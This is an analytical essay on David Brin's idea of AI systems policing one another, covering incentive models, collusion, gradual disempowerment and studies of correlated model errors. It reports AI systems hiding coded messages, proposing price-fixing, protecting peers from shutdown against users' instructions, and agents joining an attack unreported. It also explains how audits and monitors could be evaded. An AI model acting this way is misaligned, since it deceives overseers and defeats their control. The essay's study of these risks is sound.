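Brin ends the 2023 essay by admitting that he does not know whether his proposal will work, but he calls it "the only thing that possibly can". He reaches this conclusion partly by ruling out alternatives. He thinks that regulators are too slow, that AI systems will find ways around built-in ethical codes, and that the unscrupulous would ignore a moratorium. He also argues from history, calling reciprocal competition "really the only method that ever tamed human predators" in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026).

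Even if this is true of people, something else might still work on AI. Engineers can do things to a program that nobody could do to a king, such as running it through the same test a thousand times or shaping its goals before it first acts. These methods may fail against a superintelligence, but the failure of sermons and legal codes to restrain kings is poor evidence that they will.

### An invented case

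Suppose an AI called Alder spends $50 million a year on medicines for a group of hospitals. Alder secretly controls one of the suppliers and buys everything from it at 6% above the market price, which costs the hospitals about $3 million extra a year. Birch, another registered AI of similar ability, wants Alder's contract.

Birch first has to detect the overcharging. Brin wants AI systems to examine one another's operations, but he does not say what they would have a right to see. If Birch can read only published prices, Alder's look high but not necessarily dishonest. Access to all the hospitals' records may reveal the hidden link to the supplier, but also patients' private information and Alder's business methods.

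Suppose Birch finds the link and accuses Alder. Brin does not say where Birch would file the accusation or what evidence it would have to provide. Alder replies that its supplier delivers within two hours instead of two days, and that this has saved lives. Someone then has to decide whether the arrangement was corrupt or merely expensive.

In the WIRED essay, Brin openly declines to define the courtroom or police procedures for such cases. His book goes a little further, according to a summary by the AI system Claude that Brin considered accurate and published in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026). In that summary, the last chapter proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courts, scientific peer review and markets. They might end in a clear victory, a compromise or a productive stalemate. Scientists can often accept a stalemate, but the hospitals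 would still have to decide whether to keep Alder.

Every possible judge has a drawback. A human judge might be unable to follow the evidence, which is the problem peer regulation is supposed to solve. An AI judge could follow it, but someone would have to make sure the judge was honest. If each customer decides alone, Alder may lose its customers because of a rumour.

Brin also leaves the standard of judgement open. He wants AI systems to denounce behaviour that "we" consider bad, but hospitals, suppliers and governments may disagree about what that includes. He does not say how certain the judge must be, or whether Alder could appeal.

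If Alder loses, the host of its kernel might disconnect it, and others would stop dealing with it. Brin does not say who could order a reluctant host to act, how anyone would find Alder's copies, or whether its human owners would have to repay the $3 million. He also does not specify who would pay Birch's reward or how large it should be.

The reward could easily cause trouble, because Birch already has a commercial reason to accuse Alder. Suppose Birch spends 5 points preparing an accusation and earns 100 points if it succeeds. The table shows Birch's average gain if it must also pay a fine when the judge rejects its accusation.

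| Fine for a failed accusation | Weak case, 30% chance of success | Strong case, 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | +25 | +85 |
| 50 points | −10 | +80 |
| 1,000 points | −675 | −15 |

With no fine, accusers gain by bringing weak cases, and the judge will soon have a great many of them. A very large fine deters even accusers with strong evidence. The moderate fine works here only because the judge can usually tell weak cases from strong ones. If the judge were so poor that both had a 60% chance of success, no combination of reward and fine could encourage the strong cases while discouraging the weak ones.

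### Earlier versions of the idea

The roboticist Hans Moravec considered having AI systems police one another long before the current generation of models. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he described a future in which robots run companies and some might steal or cheat on their taxes. He said law-abiding companies would suppress the rogues economically, or physically if necessary, and built-in antitrust clauses would force dangerously large companies to split up. The interviewer objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people created it.

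A post from the Foresight Institute, an American future-technology non-profit, credits Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as an early and influential source. It also quotes an older piece in which Brin hoped that people would one day see many "mega minds" holding each other to account. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, had objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, because human sociability took millions of years to evolve. The post replies that the AI need not feel grateful, since the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would leave it "no other rational choice". Whether this is true depends on what the AI could obtain without belonging.

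The engineer Eric Drexler drew a similar lesson in the 1980s from human institutions that control one another. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* quotes his suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems". It argues that when every participant is small compared with the whole, each has an interest in preserving the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. This is a better reason than fairness for Brin's requirement of equal strength, because an AI that could replace all the others would no longer need those rules.

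The same chapter describes an experiment that gives reason to worry about relying on AI witnesses. Researchers gave an AI unfavourable inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep the information secret. When asked about investing in the company, the AI talked about clouds on the horizon. People mostly couldn't tell what this meant, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning. Alder and Birch might exchange offers in the same way while appearing to argue.

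The economist Robin Hanson emphasizes law more than rivalry. In the 2009 Overcoming Bias blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that people should care more about whether everyone lives under a mutually acceptable law than about whether robots share their values. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the inhabitants to respect property rights. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law with them as among themselves.

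This argument depends on robots and people sharing the same law. Robots that rely on property law to protect them from other robots have a reason not to weaken it by robbing people. In Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson sees no more reason for such robots to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate the retired. However, he assumes that the robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and stay well integrated into society.

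*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that a sufficiently powerful AI would seem to gain by taking people's property whenever it could put the property to much better use, even after the cost of stealing it. Its author was nevertheless partly persuaded by Hanson's view. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted what people want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could agree and still prefer law, if nobody knows how to make an AI want what people want.

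Drexler's later work changes what would be regulated. In his 2019 model of "Comprehensive AI Services", as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe it in a paper discussed below, superintelligent abilities arise from many specialised services working together, each with a limited task. One service might design a bridge while another tests the design. These services would not need the separate selves or competition for rewards that Brin wants AI systems to have, so they might have less reason to seek power. The combination could still do something that no single service was meant to do.

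### A market with built-in limits

The most detailed recent design, from Google DeepMind, starts from that possibility. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could plan the work, another search for company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them. Developers who tested each agent separately might not notice what the group could do.

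Tomašev and colleagues propose that these agents trade in a market separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, with controlled connections to both. The market's rules would handle much of the regulation that Brin leaves to rivals. Before Alder could take part, it would need a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner. Any agents it created would be traceable to the same owner, but this would work only for copies that Alder declared. Alder would also have to register as a purchasing agent, and could then use only the data and tools that role requires.

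Alder might have to deposit a bond to win the hospital contract. Each transaction would go into a log that agents can add to but not alter, so that investigators could trace the inflated bills to the decision that caused them. If an independent AI overseer found that Alder had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the hospitals or an insurance pool. The market could also cancel Alder's identity and freeze its other deposits.

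This answers much more fully who would judge. AI judges would also decide whether an agent had fulfilled a contract when an ordinary program could not assess the result. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents might manipulate these judges, and want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. The judges' reliability would then depend on those bodies, which would face the difficulty of testing an AI that may be more capable than they are.

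Reputation and audits would supplement the judges. Agents with poor records would lose access to parts of the market. Auditors would keep secret what triggers an investigation, and change it, because an agent that knew they investigated every price more than 5% above the norm could charge 4.9% above it. Other monitors would look for groups of supposedly independent agents that fixed prices or passed money in circles.

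Some rules would limit what agents can do even when nobody has accused them of anything. If an agent began creating other agents unusually fast or taking over a large share of computing power, the market could isolate it and restrict its resources. "Circuit breakers", like those that pause trading on stock exchanges, could slow down a few agents or stop all non-essential activity. Taxes could discourage any agent or group from accumulating too much power. Brin hopes for competitors of roughly equal strength, and these measures could help keep them equal.

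All this checking takes time and computing power, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates for which customers would pay extra, but they acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

They also keep people in the system. Trained and certified overseers would monitor the market, investigate incidents and intervene. People would check important outputs before they affected the outside world, and legislators, courts and insurers would add controls of their own. Brin expects human regulators to fall behind, so he wants a system that can run without them.

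The two positions may be closer in practice than they look. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there could be too many transactions for people to check, and that a capable system might manipulate the people checking them. They would therefore allow some automated overseers to stop agents faster than a person could. If those overseers made nearly all the decisions, human authority could become a formality.

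Whoever controlled the registry, the judges and the power to halt trading could use them against everyone else, a danger that Brin's looser arrangement tries to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture this central infrastructure. Brin distrusts central agencies, but he has trouble explaining how, without one, anyone would enforce a verdict on an AI that rejects it.

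The design remains a proposal, and its creators say many of the measures still need development. They combine several layers of defence because they expect any one of them to fail sometimes. The extra layers would help much less if the AI judges, auditors and automated overseers were all versions of the same model and shared its blind spots.

### Does history support peer regulation?

Brin bases his confidence largely on history. In *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that rules alone never restrained the powerful, and that rules began to work only when former serfs, slaves and subjects gained practical ways to hold their rulers to account. He thinks five kinds of organised competition have held the powerful to account best: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports.

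Courts fit his argument well. As in debates between AI systems, each side has a strong incentive to expose flaws in the other's case that a less expert judge would miss. A company that overcharges may lose customers to a cheaper rival even if those customers know nothing about its costs. A scientist can build a reputation by showing that a famous result is wrong. In each case, people who aren't experts benefit from competition between experts.

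All of these contests depend on outsiders to enforce their rules. A lawyer who bribes a witness risks prison, and a losing party pays because the court can seize its property. Competing companies can often earn more by agreeing to keep prices high, which is one reason governments have competition laws. Scientists can show that a colleague's data are impossible, but it is usually a university that dismisses the colleague and a funder that withdraws the money. In sports, the referee sends players off.

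When a reader wrote that "competitive games need rules and referees", Brin agreed and described politics as the way people settle on those rules. In January 2026, he wrote that every competitive system soon fails without some entity to make regulations. He wonders whether AI systems might create "just barely enough overmind" to supervise their own competition. But peer regulation was attractive partly because it needed no supreme guardian, and an overmind strong enough to enforce the rules would closely resemble one.

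Rivalry among the powerful does not by itself protect everyone else. Medieval barons were fierce rivals, and peasants often suffered when armies burned their crops. Rivalry later protected ordinary people when it took place under rules that they had some power to uphold by voting, suing, serving on juries and refusing to work.

Supporters of peer regulation often cite the United States Constitution because it sets parts of the government against one another. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* compares the framers to designers trying to restrain a superintelligence made of institutions. But members of Congress and judges are not a more intelligent species than the citizens they govern, and they depend on those citizens for taxes, soldiers and votes.

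People would have much less to bargain with in a world of superintelligent AI systems. Brin would give them a say in what counts as misconduct and let them refuse to deal with an AI that breaks the rules. That refusal would hurt an AI that earns its income from human customers, but it would have very little effect on one that trades almost entirely with other AI systems.

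## Would peer regulation last, and would it protect people?

If people had little left to bargain with, peer regulation would last only if the AI systems had their own reasons to maintain it. Ten mediocre checkers can catch nearly all misconduct if they make different mistakes and report what they find. Theorists disagree about whether superintelligent systems would report one another or collude. Even if every system behaved well, people could lose most of their influence.

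### What peer regulation needs

Peer regulation protects people only if several conditions hold at once. The systems must be similar in strength, as Brin requires, and judge independently instead of sharing blind spots. They must see enough of one another's conduct to detect wrongdoing, and gain more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. The standard they enforce must count harm to people as wrongdoing, because AI systems could keep order among themselves while taking everything people own. The penalties must hurt the offender without wrecking things people depend on.

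Some of these conditions work against each other. An AI that can inspect a rival's operations can more easily detect misconduct, but it can also use that access to make a deal with the rival. Equal strength stops one system from dominating, but it also means neither side can end a fight quickly.

### How much misconduct would the peers catch?

Suppose ten AI systems watch an eleventh. Each has a 0.3 chance of detecting any given act of misconduct and always reports what it detects. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss the act is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97% of misconduct.

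Now suppose all ten share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and 40% of misconduct falls within it. They still catch 97% of the rest, but that is only about 58% of all misconduct. Adding more peers hardly helps, since even a thousand could not catch more than 60%.

Reluctance to report does more damage. If there is no blind spot but each peer reports only one detection in twenty, each has a 1.5% chance of both detecting and reporting a given act. Ten peers then expose about 14% of misconduct. Adding peers does help here if each decides independently, but it would take about 236 in total to get back to 97%. If all the peers have agreed to stay silent, adding more of them does not help.

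An AI that weighs only gains and losses will misbehave when the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the gain. The table shows the approximate penalty needed to deter misconduct worth 10 points to the offender, assuming the offender keeps the gain even if caught.

| Peers | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and report everything | 97% | 10 |
| Share a blind spot | 58% | 17 |
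| Report one detection in twenty | 14% | 71 |
| Share a blind spot and report one in twenty | 8% | 119 |

The rows with a blind spot are too optimistic if the offender has found it, because no penalty deters misconduct that nobody will notice.

Penalties are also limited, because an AI cannot lose more than it has. If an AI that controls 5% of the world's resources tries to seize the rest and fails, its peers can take only that 5%. An AI that values every extra share equally will therefore try if its chance of success is above 5%. One that cares more about keeping what it has would be more cautious, but deterrence is still weakest against an attempt to take everything, which is where people need it most.

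### Who pays the checker?

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. On paper, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, and the regulator could close a plant that broke the rules. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many of the audits were false. When auditors working under these rules reported on particles in the air, only 7% of their readings were above the legal limit, but when independent engineers measured the same pollution, 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about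 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken any.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for new audit terms. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

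Under the old terms, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut these false readings by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of terms at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new ones, so a change in which firms did the audits cannot explain the result. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. This fits the deterrence rule, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

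The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because all the changes were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for instance, auditors could accept a higher fee and still take bribes. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised.

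Rival AI systems would start with one advantage over Gujarat's auditors, because their income would not come from the systems they check. That advantage disappears if one company owns both systems, or if the checker rents its computing power from the firm whose AI it inspects. Even if an AI checker does not care about money, its developer does, and the developer decides how to train it.

Gujarat's reform also relied on engineers who could measure smoke as well as the auditors could. People could not repeat a superintelligence's checks in this way. Duflo and colleagues mention a substitute that economists have suggested, which is to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. People could plant misconduct and reward the AI systems that expose it. This would work until the systems learned to tell planted cases from real ones.

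### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

AI systems might partly maintain the condition of similar strength themselves. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans asks why an AI would create another AI that could overpower it. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example from Nick Bostrom. This AI operates in what economists call a jungle economy, in which any agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. The stronger agent loses nothing by doing so, and weaker agents cannot join forces.

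If this AI could make itself stronger, and each increase in strength brought in more resources than it used, it would continue until it had taken everything. Gans adds two assumptions that change the outcome.

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI starts with no power, so it has to decide whether to switch on a power-seeking AI. That AI would be stronger, have a different goal and seek a lot of resources, the same features that make an AI dangerous to the people who switch it on. The paperclip AI leaves it off because the power-seeking AI would take everyone's metal, including the paperclip AI's, and there would be no paperclips.

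The AI will still switch on research AIs, because they do not gather power and it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs have the same reason not to create a power-seeking AI. All of these AIs remain too weak to seize anything, so they have to trade for what they want, and people end up no worse off than before.

The result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, because there is then no separate successor that could threaten it. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible.

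The argument also fails if an AI is better than people at giving its successor the right goal, which Gans doubts. Suppose the paperclip AI tells its successor to gather power, hand over the proceeds and then stop. The successor could never be certain that it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep going. But the argument needs more than doubt about control. Say the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips on its own, a million with an obedient successor and none with a disobedient one. If it maximises the expected number, it will take the risk whenever the chance of obedience is above 0.1%. Gans's AI refuses because in his model it is sure to lose control.

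Nothing in Gans's model prevents a person or a government from building a power-seeking AI directly. He also rules out coalitions, so he doesn't consider AI systems that are individually weak but seize resources together. If his reasoning holds, AI systems would have a motive to stop one another from building something stronger, since it would threaten them all, but the model doesn't show that they would succeed.

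### Could one system outgrow its rivals?

A small difference in growth rates is enough to upset a balance of power. If one of five equally strong systems doubles its strength every six months and the others every seven, after seven years it will be four times as strong as each rival and as strong as all four combined. An alliance against it would have worked in the second year but might fail in the eighth.

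Millidge (2026) thinks a world with several powerful AI systems is more likely than a world with one. He expects diminishing returns to intelligence, and he expects physical limits to slow the growth of computing hardware. Leading developers are also close in ability. A leader would therefore probably not pull away before its rivals caught up, and they could form coalitions against it in the meantime, as states have often done against a rising power.

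The coalition argument assumes that the rivals notice the lead, agree on what it means and act while they still can. A leader could hide part of its ability, or offer one rival a good position in return for staying out. Millidge also says the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is much easier, a system can survive next to a rival several times its strength. If a surprise attack can disable every opponent at once, even a brief lead could become permanent.

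### Would the systems make a deal without people?

Even if no system outgrows the rest, the systems could agree to stop policing one another and divide up what people own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that systems much cleverer than people would see the benefit of such a deal. They would not have to share any goals, since an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples would each prefer half the world to being switched off.

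Yudkowsky adds that people might be unable to join the bargaining. If superintelligent systems can predict one another's reasoning, each can choose to cooperate only with those it expects to keep their word. People could not predict a superintelligence's reasoning, so they could not know whether its promise to them was sincere. Anyone who could know this would have little need for rival AI systems, because a single trustworthy one would be enough.

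Setting the systems' goals against each other removes the temptation to collude only if whatever one gains, the other loses. But the same reasoning allows other alliances, such as the paperclip AI siding with people against the staple AI. Two systems that had divided the world would also each have to worry that the other might later take it all. AI systems have less reason to ally with people, however, once people control very little that is useful.

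The number of systems also affects how hard a deal is to keep. Suppose people own 40 units of wealth. If two AI systems split it, each gains 20, so people would have to offer an informer more than 20. If twenty systems split it, each gains only 2, so a reward slightly above 2 would tempt any of them. One informer is enough if the plot needs every system to join and people can protect the informer afterwards.

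Eric Drexler thinks designers can arrange such conditions deliberately. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists circumstances that help collusion and others that disrupt it. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints both lists, which the table puts in plainer words.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
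| A plot works even if some refuse to join | A plot fails unless everyone joins |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others did | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it |
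| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that engineers would mostly choose the right-hand column anyway. To get a good answer to a hard question, they would have several different systems propose answers and others look for faults. They would often use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems. A critic that exposed a false answer could foil a plot among the other systems.

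This is a strong reply to the idea that clever systems must collude, but it gives much less support to the kind of peer regulation David Brin proposes. The lasting, registered identities in his scheme help honest systems decide whom to trust, but they also help members of a cartel see who has broken their agreement and punish them later. Drexler's systems answer questions for designers who control what the systems know and whom they can talk to. Someone who gives AI systems the independence of citizens loses most of that control.

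Drexler's plan also has people choose between competing proposals, with AI advisers to point out the problems. People must then be able to tell sound criticisms from false ones, so the limits on weaker judges apply here too.

AI systems can collude without plotting against humanity, for example by fixing prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, and cites a business simulation in which a Claude model proposed common prices to rival agents on its own initiative.

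Robin Hanson argues that law could protect people in another way, since AI systems might leave people alone even if they could easily agree to rob them. Suppose trade among AI systems is worth 1,000 points a year to them and depends on secure property. Taking everything people own would gain them 10 points. If the theft made AI systems trust property law even 2% less, they would lose 20 points of trade, so they would do better to leave people's savings alone.

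That calculation fails if the systems can make an exception for people without weakening the law among themselves. Human societies have often done something similar, protecting citizens' property while taking land from people they did not count as citizens. Hanson's comparison with immigration raises a similar problem. In the Overcoming Bias post, he allows that people in a democracy might worry about newcomers who could vote to overturn the law that lets them prosper. AI systems that wrote and interpreted the law would be in a similar position. One commenter on the post agreed that law matters more than shared values but objected that it must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. The protection Hanson expects from law would then depend on the balance of power among AI systems, which law was supposed to make less important.

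### When enforcement becomes war

If peers rarely expose misconduct, only severe penalties deter it, and these are the most dangerous to carry out. An AI that expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose by resisting, and if it runs factories or power stations, trying to punish it could do more harm than the original offence. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or the loss of one contract, give an AI a reason to submit, but they deter misconduct only when exposure is likely.

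Fear can also start a fight when nobody has done anything wrong. If whoever attacks first is likely to win, a system that would prefer peace may still attack because it expects its rival to. A book chapter from the Foresight Institute treats this first-strike instability as a danger that humanity would have to survive before any single AGI came to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) covers a similar problem between states, citing differing views on whether they could deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, and work on the risk that the race will lead to preventive attacks.

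Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that, under current law, people and AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below show what one side gets in such a dilemma.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have, including the right to make contracts and own property. In the example, if trade raised the value of mutual peace from 3 to 5, each side would do better by staying at peace with a peaceful partner. Attacking would still be better against a partner who was about to attack, so each side would need some assurance that the other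 would not.

With more participants, there are more sides to reassure. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several AGIs has nothing to lose by seizing power, it could destabilise the whole group. The paper does not prove this, and peer regulation is meant to deal with such a system. Still, much depends on whether the others could stop one offender without a general war.

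### How people could lose influence although no system misbehaves

Even if the peers are equally strong, honest and peaceful, they could still preside over a world in which people hardly matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from human interests without anyone planning it.

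The economy shows how this might happen. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income is paid for labour. People earn money by working, and how they spend it steers production towards what they want. A firm can save money by replacing its staff with AI, and may go out of business if it doesn't. That makes sense for each firm, but if nearly every firm does it, most people lose both their wages and their influence as customers.

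People could become richer while this was happening. For example, people might at first direct 95% of spending and AI systems 5%. If people's spending then grew by 2% a year and the AI systems' by 10%, after fifty years people would have about 2.7 times as much to spend, but their share would have fallen to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

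A state that no longer needs its people may treat them differently too. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position, and with automated police it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

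Peer regulation has no obvious answer to harm that comes from millions of lawful decisions combined, because there is no offender to report. Every AI might obey its owner, keep its contracts and tell the truth. A standard that takes human interests into account would have to cover the combined effect of those decisions, and the AIs would have to object to things their own owners wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that separate institutions can influence one another against people's interests just as well as they can correct one another. A government can regulate an industry, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without jobs, but they then rely for that income on a state that no longer depends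 on them.

This outcome is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause a political revolt or a financial crisis that halts investment in AI. Shareholders could keep some influence without working, and voters could act while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but expect growing pressure to give AI more authority as it becomes more useful.

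Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue or restrict what AI systems may own. Restricting ownership would conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights for the sake of peace. Such limits also cost money, so companies would try to avoid them and countries without them might grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard them mostly as stopgaps.

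Another of their suggestions, closer to peer regulation, is to give each person an AI delegate that represents that person's interests and works fast enough to keep up with the other systems. Unlike a rival seeking a reward, a delegate would be responsible for noticing when lawful decisions left its person worse off. It would need to understand what that person wanted and remain loyal under pressure, so people would first have to solve alignment for the delegates, the problem that peer regulation was meant to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

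## What have AI systems done when set to check one another?

AI delegates and AI rivals can protect people only if they notice what other systems do wrong and act on it. Much of the research on whether current systems can do this is discouraging. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and models have protected one another from shutdown in tests. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI joined an attack on another company, and investigators found no agent that had told a person. But hardly any of these systems had a reason to expose the others, and AI tools assigned to find misconduct found a good deal of it.

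### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second checker is useful only if it catches what the first one misses. The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of this, because good models agree most of the time by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%.

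Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, called error consistency:

(observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If the same two models matched on 94% of questions, the score would be 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Both models would then be wrong on 7% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, and the second model would catch three in ten of the first one's mistakes rather than nine in ten.

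Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how confident each model was in each option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare how 130 models answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different internal design did not seem to prevent it.

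*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in collections of up to 349 models. Some pairs had an obvious reason to fail together, such as two Meta models, one built on the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which had no public link that the researchers knew of, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Using a checker from a different company therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

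Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions.

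That last figure is somewhat encouraging for David Brin's proposal, because his AI systems would not settle disputes by vote. One dissenter could win by producing evidence, such as a statute the others had overlooked. But 98.4% overstates the dissenters' legal knowledge. If each question had four options, at least one of fifteen models guessing independently would be right about 98.7% of the time. A judge would still have to distinguish an answer based on the law from a lucky guess.

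These are exam questions with fixed answers, and a superintelligence would presumably get nearly all of them right. Its remaining mistakes would matter more because they would be the hardest for people to spot. The trend suggests that other AI systems might share those mistakes, but Goel and colleagues do not know what causes the trend, so they cannot say whether it will continue.

### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

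Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers that 39 others wrote to 8,707 questions. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. The 39 models separately answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, so the researchers could compare the judges' scores with the models' real accuracy.

Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

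Accuracy explains part of the correlation. Accurate models deserve high scores, and they resemble accurate judges because both are often right. When Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell but remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the resulting answer as correct, even if it has no loyalty to related models. The rewards and penalties in Brin's scheme could not fix this, because a checker cannot report an error it does not recognize.

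Goel and colleagues also found that differences between models are useful. In another experiment, they trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen language tasks. The stronger models became 7.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and they gained most on tasks where the two models had initially differed most. Someone choosing a group of AI checkers could therefore measure how similar the models are and pick ones that make different mistakes. Making a given model less like other models without making it less capable is harder, and Goel and colleagues call it an open problem.

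### Will a model act against a peer?

A checker that notices misconduct must also be willing to act on it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that all eight leading models it tested sometimes disobeyed their users' instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

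The test scenarios may have encouraged this behaviour. The researchers did not tell the models to protect anyone, but described their past dealings with the other model. Language models learn from many stories in which companions rescue each other, and a prompt that introduces a companion and then puts it in danger may suggest that kind of plot. The behaviour was stronger when the other model had been cooperative, as this explanation would predict, but it also occurred when the other model had been uncooperative, which fits less well.

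A separate experiment by Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, helps narrow down the cause. Four models faced decisions about shutdown, with and without another model involved. When the decision concerned its own shutdown and no other model was mentioned, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2%. With a peer present, the rates rose to 43% and 83%.

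The threat of shutdown alone therefore did not make these two models resist, but mentioning a peer did. The models may tend to side with other AI systems, or the extra information may have changed what they took the task to be. A useful control would give a model the same history with a human colleague or an ordinary spreadsheet program. If the model protected those just as often, loyalty among AI systems would explain little of the behaviour.

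Even if the scenarios encouraged the behaviour, real work could encourage it too. Brin's registered AI systems would deal with one another repeatedly and know each other's records, so they would have the kind of shared history that strengthened the effect. They would also be competitors, unlike the models in these experiments. Yang found that the four models differed widely, with some overriding the decision, some refusing and some complying fully, so developers have a reason to test a model before making it a checker.

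### The Hugging Face incident

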